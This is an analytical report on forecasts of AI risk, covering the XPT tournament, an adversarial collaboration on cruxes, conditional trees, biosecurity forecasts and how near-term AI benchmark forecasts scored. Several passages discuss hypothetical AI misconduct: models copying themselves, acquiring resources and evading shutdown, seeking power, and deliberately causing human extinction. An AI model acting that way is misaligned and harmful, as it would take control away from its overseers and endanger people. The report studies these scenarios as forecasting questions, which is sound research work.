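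This probably raised the experts' estimates, but it probably does not explain the whole gap. AI Impacts recruited far more researchers without mentioning risk, and in 2023 their median was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. That question was broader and had no deadline, but the result does not suggest that the XPT's 3% came from an exceptionally alarmed group. The nuclear specialists were also far more worried than superforecasters about extinction from nuclear weapons, although effective altruists usually rank that risk well below extinction from AI. Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. The groups may therefore have differed in how dangerous they thought the world was in general, as well as in what they knew about AI.

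The small number of AI specialists is a more serious problem for comparisons outside the two risk questions. During the tournament, five of them gave a median chance of 25% that world output would jump by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. In the follow-up survey, 23 AI specialists gave a median of 5% on the same question. The superforecasters' median barely changed, from 2.75% to 3%, so the gap between the groups shrank from 22 percentage points to 2. The same 23 specialists gave a 15% chance that "transformative AI", which the survey defined by the same jump in output, would arrive by 2070. At least some of them must have answered inconsistently, because anything that happens by 2070 also happens by 2100.

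Several participants described the discussions as slow and tiring. In a comment under the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. His teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A superforecaster wrote elsewhere that discussion produced very little after the first couple of weeks, and that the organisers had spread people over too many questions. Others complained of careless answers, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than by 2050. One commenter's claim that the institute had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster is unverified, but several people made the general complaints. Participants may not have heard the other side's best arguments, which could explain why so few changed their minds.

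The last main criticism is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to numbers they have just seen. The background material for the AI risk question listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, admitted that the team had been surprised when the format and examples in its survey of the public changed the answers by a factor of almost a million. The employee expected a weaker effect in the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought carefully about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

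A critic replied that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates by a factor of a thousand. This is a fair objection to taking 0.38% or 3% literally, but it does less to explain why the groups differed, since both saw the same list of earlier estimates and answered in the same format. Anchoring could explain the gap only if it affected the experts much more strongly than the superforecasters, and the tournament did not vary the format to test this.

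## Searching for the source of the disagreement, 2023 to 2025

After four months of discussion in the XPT, AI specialists still rated human extinction from AI about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute then looked for the cause of the disagreement. In one project, people from both sides searched together for near-term events that would change their minds. In another, AI experts identified early signs of danger. In a third study, published in 2025, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about the narrower risk of people causing epidemics with the help of AI.

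### An adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents practise stating each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their views. The eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

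The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The organisers picked people for their opposing views, so this gap doesn't measure how far experts and superforecasters differ in general.

Critics of the XPT had suspected that its participants never understood the other side's arguments. This time the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and both tried to summarise the other's position. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as their opponents would have. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of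 the six attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk. Simple misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, though people can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

People also hold on to their beliefs in disagreements outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

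### Measuring what would change a forecaster's mind

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's belief about a larger question. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and developed four that were meant to take about an hour.

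For each crux C, participants gave its probability and the probability of catastrophe, U, if it happened. The organisers then worked out what each participant's forecast implied if it did not happen. From these numbers they calculated the value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects her log score on catastrophe to improve once she knows the answer to the crux. The following formula, with logarithms to base 10, reproduces their published example:

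Value of information = H(U) − [P(C) × H(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × H(U if not C)]

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p)

H is the penalty a forecaster expects under the log score when she gives an event probability p. In the example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance, so H is 0.2173. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28% (H = 0.2575), and if not, it will fall to 15.7% (H = 0.1888). The weighted average of the two H values is 0.2128, and the crux is worth the difference from 0.2173, or 0.0045. A perfect question, one that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen, would be worth the full 0.2173. Alice's crux is worth about 2% of that, and Rosenberg and colleagues count it as a fairly good one.

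Sceptics could not have had large expected updates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise her forecast to 1%, because her possible future forecasts must average 0.1%. Dividing the expected update by its maximum value makes the two groups easier to compare, but a small result may still reflect a forecaster's initial confidence more than the quality of the question.

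### The best cruxes for 2030

The table gives group medians for some of the most informative questions. For comparison, the initial medians for catastrophe were 25% and 0.10%. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

| Development by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
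| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |

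Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers scored 2.4% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably assuming that such people would change their minds only if surprising new evidence appeared, rather than just deferring to their peers. If so, these cruxes show whom each group trusts but not what the evidence would be.

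The question about copying and shutdown was the most promising for narrowing the gap. The question is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body will reach this conclusion by the end of 2030. Counting its short and long versions together, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

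| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they do | 15% | 31.5% | |

The organisers combined the two probabilities in the last row into a single probability of about 22%. Using that figure, the expected gap is 21.7 points, about one point smaller than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35%, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement.

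Even this small reduction depends on using the compromise figure of 22%. With Yael's estimate of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because her two possible forecasts must average to her current one. The gap is likely to narrow only if she has overestimated the chance that evaluators will find these abilities. If they do find them, she and Blake will be further apart in percentage points than before.

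Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with two imaginary people, one who puts extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both consider extinction 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second 44%. Nearly all their disagreement would vanish in 2030, when they learned whether the growth had happened. No question in the exercise came close to this. However, the organisers did not ask how participants would respond to several surprises at once, so the near-term cruxes may together explain more of the disagreement than any one of them does alone.

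The question about evaluators will still be useful for scoring, because either answer will separate the groups' medians far more clearly than another year without a catastrophe. The medians of 25% and 1% will get log scores of −1.39 and −4.61 if the answer is yes, and −0.29 and −0.01 if it is no.

### Early signs from experts' conditional trees

The institute had already begun a second search for informative questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether experts who build conditional trees come up with useful forecasting questions about AI risk. A conditional tree is a simplified map of how events could lead to an outcome. It branches on whether an early event happens, and the outcome has a different probability on each branch.

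According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalists. The outcome at the end of the tree was AI reducing the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. The institute put the four most informative signs on Metaculus, where anyone could forecast the outcome with and without each of them:

- By 2030, AI causes an "administrative disempowerment", roughly a loss of official control to an AI system.
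- Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030.
- By 2050, someone shuts down an AI system because it has been seeking power.
- By 2050, AI causes a catastrophe and the response is insufficient.

The revenue question is trend-like and the other three are event-like. It is on the list even though the adversarial collaboration had found near-term economic growth uninformative. In that study, the median participant in each group would not have changed her forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% or more from 2023 to 2030. Several participants pointed out that the economy had grown that fast before without AI. Revenue from deep learning measures more directly how widely people use AI, which may be why forecasters found it more informative. Growth mattered to the concerned group only when it was extreme. Whether world output would grow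 by more than 15% in any year before 2070 was worth 8.9% of the maximum to their median participant, more than any crux for 2030. But participants in the two groups together split almost evenly on whether such growth would raise or lower the risk.

### Near-term forecasts, including policy

The cruxes also include forecasts of AI policy from both sides, which the XPT's published AI results lack. The table shows median forecasts for outcomes by 2030. The labels are this report's, and the odds ratios compare the concerned group with the sceptics.

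| Outcome by 2030 | Type | Concerned | Sceptics | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US requires tests of AI systems before deployment | Event-like | 80% | 10% | 36 |
| US and China join a funded intergovernmental body on AI safety | Event-like | 25% | 15% | 1.9 |
| Enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months | Event-like | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |
| US growth averages at least 4% from 2023 | Trend-like | 25% | 10% | 3.0 |
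| Corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | Trend-like | 12% | 5% | 2.6 |

The groups disagreed on compulsory testing about as sharply as they did on the METR question, where the odds ratio was 33. They were closer on the other two policies than on either trend. So the common summary that the two sides disagree on policy fits only one of these three policies. These figures are only a rough guide to what experts and superforecasters think about policy, because participants spent ten minutes or less on each answer and the groups were small and hand-picked.

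### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected powerful AI, which they defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

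The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the two groups put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and 30%, an odds ratio of only 1.6. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents this as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. Many sceptics did call their own forecasts worryingly high, but the two groups may have had different disasters in mind. Of the listed bad outcomes before 2100, the sceptics thought the most likely was people misusing AI in ways that made life much worse (4%), while the concerned group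 thought it was AI deliberately causing extinction (12%). The similar totals are therefore only weak evidence that the groups share a view of the long-run danger.

Even the question about when AI would displace humans may have been ambiguous. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asked whether it covered people who follow the advice of AI systems that serve their interests, or people who gradually merge with AI. The commenter considered extinction about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes as a whole. But broadening the outcome did not close the gap by itself. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%.

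### A biological risk on which the groups agreed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how this risk would change if AI reached certain abilities.

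The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5%, a fivefold increase in the odds, if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It was 1.25% if AI gave half of all non-experts a dangerous laboratory ability, and 0.4% if AI companies and laboratory suppliers also adopted strong safeguards. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar but gives no figures for them in its summary. With probabilities this small, the two groups' estimates could be close in percentage points and still differ considerably in odds.

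Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Both groups had agreed on a date at least five years too late. The experts' conditional forecasts implied that they should then raise their risk estimates to about 1.5%, unless the early result convinced them that the test predicted danger less well than they had assumed.

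Active Site, a research organisation, later tested whether access to language models in mid-2025 helped people do laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. Forecasts had rarely converged in the arguments about extinction, but they did here, once forecasters had new measurements and knew one another's views.

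Experts and superforecasters may have been closer on this risk than on AI catastrophe in 2022 partly because the horizon was much shorter. That can't be the whole reason, since in the XPT the odds ratio for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 35, higher than for 2100. Another possible reason is that the biological study told participants which abilities to assume, so they did not need to agree on when AI would have them. Yet in the adversarial collaboration, the medians were still 25% and 1% when participants assumed that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown.

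The most plausible remaining reasons are the outcome being forecast and the people forecasting it. Epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths have happened before, so forecasters can start from a historical rate and adjust it, even if few or none of those epidemics were man-made. The experts worked in biology and biosecurity, and the institute had not chosen them for their views on AI. The study changed both the outcome and the people at once, so it can't separate their effects.

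### Beliefs about AI or starting points

The two sides may disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe because they have different beliefs about how AI works. Or they may start from different assumptions about anything unprecedented, in which case they would disagree as much about other disasters with no historical rate.

The survey of outcomes before 2100 allows a partial test. For AI deliberately causing extinction, the medians were 12% and 0.02%, an odds ratio of about 680. For people using AI to cause extinction, they were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of 17. Both outcomes are unprecedented and require something to kill everyone, so the ratios should be closer if general caution about such events were the main cause of the disagreement. The much larger disagreement over deliberate action by AI suggests that beliefs about AI's goals matter a great deal.

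The concerned group thought that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would seek resources and try to stop people from switching it off, so humans would be in its way. Sceptics replied that AI could have countless goals that do not require killing anyone, and that systems trained on human data would probably absorb human values. One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought that several other sceptics would find this high.

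The XPT is evidence for the second explanation. Measured in odds, specialists and superforecasters were almost as far apart on nuclear extinction as on AI extinction, and beliefs about AI can't explain the disagreement about nuclear extinction. The adversarial collaboration probably overstates the importance of such beliefs, because its organisers chose participants for their views on AI.

The two sides started from different base rates. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Each side also expected the other to carry the burden of proof. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die by 2100, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before giving much weight to a theory with many steps. The concerned group answered that many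 things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and that past rates are a poor guide to a technology this powerful.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* shows how ignorance can produce such a split. If a die has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every possible star will say 4/6. Both are reasonable answers to different questions, since the first measures how much the evidence supports a star and the second how much it leaves open. Sceptics who ask for proof of danger reason more like the first person, and concerned participants who ask for proof of safety reason more like the second.

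The two explanations overlap. Nobody has yet observed the goals of an AI far more capable than people, so a forecaster's view of those goals depends partly on how far she trusts theoretical arguments, and that trust is itself a kind of starting point. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, on the forum LessWrong, adds that a shared list of cruxes can miss the difference between people who divide the problem differently. It suggests taking another person's chain of steps and filling in one's own probabilities. If a sceptic and a concerned participant did this, a difference mainly over whether AI would have dangerous goals would favour the first explanation, while moderate differences at every step would favour the second.

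The evidence so far suggests that beliefs about AI's goals explain much of the gap between the hand-picked groups of 2023, while general starting points probably matter more for the wider gap between experts and superforecasters in the XPT. Asking the same people about other unprecedented events would test this more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute lists a similar open question: whether the two groups would also differ in how much they trust theoretical arguments in debates unrelated to AI.

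## How the 2022 tournament's near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. The tournament is usually described as having 59 questions, so the 172 probably include each deadline as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in September 2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more.

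According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament's organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. When the questions are sorted by type afterwards, the three about AI benchmarks are trend-like. A fourth AI question asked when a system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is mixed, because the date depends on a steady trend in ability and on someone entering or testing a system.

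### Four results on AI

Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, which Hypermind's forecasters had also underestimated. The third, QuALITY, tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students, in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that forecasters gave to what happened, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the resulting log scores.

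| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Log score, superforecasters | Log score, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | −2.38 | −1.54 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | −2.63 | −1.39 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | −1.60 | −0.83 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | −3.77 | −2.45 |
| Average probability, total log score | 9.7% | 24.6% | −10.38 | −6.21 |

For the benchmarks, these probabilities most likely mean the chance of a score at least as high as the one that models reached. If so, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many questions. She would give 25% or less on about one question in four, so the experts' 25% on MMLU is an ordinary miss.

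The stronger evidence of bias is that all four results were on the same side. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have all four figures at or below 43.5%, as the experts did, in about one of every 28 sets of four questions, and all four at or below 20.1%, as the superforecasters did, in about one of every 600. The questions were not independent, so both results are less unusual than these odds suggest, but the superforecasters' errors are still much harder to attribute to bad luck than the experts'.

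### Sixty-five to one

Adding log scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the totals in the table can be turned into a single ratio. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did, and gave the other three results 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability. Multiplied together, these ratios come to about 65. Someone who started with no preference between the two sets of forecasts, and who treated the four results as independent, would now favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1.

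The ratio of 65 to 1 overstates the evidence because the four results aren't independent. Better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks, and similar systems won gold at the Olympiad, so a forecaster who was wrong about the general pace of progress would have been wrong on all four questions for the same reason. If the four results amounted to a single piece of evidence, a fair ratio would be close to 2.8 to 1, the typical ratio for one question. The right ratio is somewhere between 2.8 to 1 and 65 to 1.

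The Olympiad question also favours those who expected faster progress. Forecasters had to predict when AI would win a gold medal, so the institute could score the question in 2025 only because AI had already succeeded. If AI had still been far from a gold medal, the question would have stayed open and would not have counted in the superforecasters' favour. The three benchmark questions do not have this problem. Without the Olympiad question, the product falls from 65 to 17.

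A shortage of experts may be another weakness. Some of the tournament's other questions drew only a few AI specialists, and if these did too, one or two people could have moved the experts' figures considerably.

### Whether the groups agreed about benchmarks

From the common summary, a reader would expect the two groups to have given similar forecasts for AI benchmarks and very different ones for catastrophe. The next table compares the gaps between the two groups' forecasts, including those on two questions that nobody can score yet.

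| Question | Gap in percentage points | Odds ratio, experts to superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| QuALITY | 23.4 | 3.1 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| MMLU | 17.8 | 4.3 |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 8.0 | 9.8 |

In percentage points, the groups were further apart on each of the four AI results than on extinction. In odds, they were closer on the AI results. Odds ratios multiply, so their sizes are best compared by their logarithms, and on that scale the gaps on the AI results were between about half and 70% of the gap on extinction. Even so, an odds ratio of 4.3 is a large difference between two groups who had access to the same published scores. The summary is right that the groups disagreed less on benchmarks, at least in odds, but wrong if it means that they expected the same results.

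Experts gave two to three and a half times as much probability to what happened as superforecasters did, but a reader who saw only the median forecasts could easily have missed this. On MATH, superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance that the score that was achieved would be reached, and experts gave a 21.4% chance. If each group's forecast was a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, that score would be about 13 points above the superforecasters' median and about 8 points above the experts', so the medians would be only 5 points apart. The same calculation gives gaps of 7 points for QuALITY and 8 for MMLU, which would also look modest on a scale from 0 to 100.

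The comparison covers only test results. The groups' forecasts of computing costs for 2024 also differed, but the institute's summary of the outcomes includes no figure for those costs. Such a figure would be a useful check, since a group could expect rapid progress on tests without expecting companies to pay much more for it.

### Equal accuracy overall

The questions used different units, so the institute reports overall accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. The usual way to standardise is to subtract the average participant's error on a question from each participant's error, and divide by the standard deviation of the errors on that question. The results can then be averaged across questions.

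In an invented example, a forecaster is wrong by $3 on the price of hydrogen, where the average error is $3.50 and the standard deviation of the errors is $1. She is also wrong by 16 points on a benchmark, where the average error is 20 points and the standard deviation is 8. Her two results count equally when measured in standard deviations, because each is half a standard deviation better than average.

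This method removes any error that all participants shared. If every participant's error on the benchmark had been 20 points larger, their standardised scores would not have changed. Equal standardised scores therefore mean that two groups were about equally accurate, but both may have been far off.

The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve. The difference was not statistically significant. The 38 questions, several on closely related subjects, are too few to show that the groups are equally good, but they are enough to rule out either group being far ahead overall. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which the institute equates with the difference between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. That gap is about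 ten times the largest one between the tournament's groups.

The experts' lead on AI is consistent with such a small overall gap because the AI results cover only four of the 38 questions. If experts had led by half a standard deviation on each of those four and tied on the other 34, their overall lead would have been 0.05 standard deviations. They would have needed to lead by 1.7 standard deviations on each of the four to produce an overall lead of 0.18 from those questions alone.

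The overall figure also pools experts from different fields. The institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields, such as AI specialists on AI and climate specialists on climate. The result describes experts in general, so it is a poor guide to whether to believe superforecasters or AI specialists about AI.

### The opposite error on climate technology

Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. Both underestimated the cost of hydrogen, experts by more than superforecasters. Their errors were far larger for direct air capture, in which machines remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Superforecasters expected these machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but they captured only 0.01 million.

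In both fields, the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI specialists may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed. But people who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, in which case the AI specialists were more accurate because their field happened to move quickly. Two climate results are too few to decide between these explanations, but they are a reason not to treat the 65 to 1 figure as a measure of expertise alone.

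Later forecasts about AI have followed the same order. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters were among the furthest behind, AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. This fits either explanation, because the most optimistic group will usually look the best informed when a technology advances faster than most people expect.

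Todd, whose forecasts mostly underestimated the pace of progress, gives two reasons for his early mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects another two points will guess far too low.

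The second reason explains little of the XPT's errors on MATH and MMLU. The best scores on both were already above 50% by mid-2022, so they could not double. Participants who knew about the MATH record had just seen it rise by more than 40 points in a year. They more likely expected progress to slow sharply after such a jump, as the teams discussing training efficiency did.

### Why simple rules beat individual forecasters

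Individual participants did not beat either the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. The median of their forecasts was more accurate than individual participants were by about one standard deviation, which on a bell curve is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

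The median of a group's forecasts can be more accurate than a no-change forecast even when most of the group's members are less accurate. Suppose a quantity rises from 100 to 104, and five people had forecast 85, 95, 106, 112 and 130. The no-change forecast is wrong by 4. The five people are wrong by 19, 9, 2, 8 and 26, an average of 12.8, and only one of them beats the no-change forecast. Their median, 106, is wrong by 2. The group had some insight into the direction of change, but most members added a large personal error that the no-change forecast avoids. Taking the median removes much of that error, but not the errors that nearly everyone shared, such as the overestimates of direct air capture.

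As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, the baselines also benefited from the many questions about quantities that change slowly and events that were unlikely. On the AI benchmarks, a no-change forecast would have been very poor because scores rose well beyond their 2022 levels. The overall result therefore doesn't show that assuming no change is a good way to forecast AI.

### Improbable events that did not happen

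On a short list of rare events, a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each would usually score worse than one who always forecast no change. If 20 independent events each have a 2% chance of happening, there is a 67% chance that none of them happens. In that case, giving 2% each time would produce a Brier score of 0.0004, while giving 0% each time would produce a perfect score of 0.

The difference in Brier score is tiny, but standardising can magnify it. If most participants gave probabilities of a few percent, their errors would all be very small, and so would the standard deviation. Dividing by it could make a difference of less than a thousandth as large as the gap between a good and a bad benchmark forecast. Standardising each question separately therefore risks heavily rewarding people for saying 0% instead of 2%.

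Events that don't occur provide some evidence about accuracy. If a group gives ten independent events a 30% chance each and none occurs, the group is probably wrong, because that result had less than a 3% chance by its own forecasts. Such evidence is much weaker for comparing two groups that both gave low probabilities. Suppose experts give each of 20 independent events a 3% chance, superforecasters give each a 0.3% chance, and none occurs. The experts' forecasts imply a 54% chance of that result and the superforecasters' forecasts imply a 94% chance, so it favours the superforecasters by only 1.7 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 84 such events, with none occurring.

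The XPT's groups differed by similar factors on extinction caused by AI, but we can't observe 84 comparable and independent events to test those forecasts. Karger and colleagues noted this difficulty before the tournament, describing the available proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive". A year without a biological attack may help us assess forecasts of biological attacks, but it is very little evidence about whether an AI system will one day try to kill everyone.

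*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay first published in 2024, goes further, arguing that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI because, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast, they do not come from a validated model or method. The essay does not object to forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises the institute's later panel on AI. The XPT's scores support the claim that these estimates lack a validated method, since none of the 38 outcomes tests a method for estimating the chance of extinction. The scores do not settle whether a government should ignore such estimates, because it may have to decide how much to spend on a danger before anyone has a validated way to measure it.

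### Questions that close in 2030

The next group of XPT questions closes in 2030. Several about AI and its economic effects are trend-like, including US spending on computer research and development, the share of US output that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries working or looking for work. These will show whether the groups also underestimated AI's effects outside benchmarks. Other questions cover global temperature, solar and wind power, hydrogen and direct air capture, so the institute can check whether optimism about climate technology lasted beyond 2024.

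The event-like questions include whether nuclear weapons will cause significant casualties and how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will be declared. Both groups expected about two such emergencies, so the result will show how accurate they were but not which group was more accurate.

The clearest event-like question on AI in this group is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI specialists put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. A "yes" would favour the specialists' forecast by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought it more likely. Only five specialists contributed to the 9% figure, so even a "yes" would be weaker evidence about the two groups than the 9-to-1 ratio suggests.

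## One-year forecasts for 2025 and their outcomes

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey that asked the same people both trend-like and event-like questions. Respondents forecast the end-of-year values of seven measured quantities and gave the probability of four decisions by OpenAI about how dangerous its models were. The organisers, who published the results in early 2026, did not sort the questions into these two kinds, but the seven quantities are clearly trend-like and the four decisions event-like.

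### The respondents

In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. They reached its 421 respondents through social media, a mailing list and their own networks. The respondents were fairly junior, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers. About 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less.

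Half of the forecasting survey's respondents also thought that by 2030 AI would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed at about the same time put the equivalent date at 2042, though their definition included physical work. The forecasting survey did not recruit separate groups of superforecasters and domain experts, so it can't show whether the two agree. It is more useful for comparing how one crowd did on different questions.

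### Five benchmarks

The five benchmarks test skills that matter for automating AI research. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in Python software, and Cybench uses problems from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath consists of very hard math problems.

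| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

A no-change forecast would have done far worse on all five. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, it would have missed by 26 points, while the median forecast missed by 7. The respondents also avoided the large, uniform underestimates that XPT participants had made on benchmarks.

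Some of the results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other new models might have scored higher. The organisers first put the OSWorld result at 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. OSWorld's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

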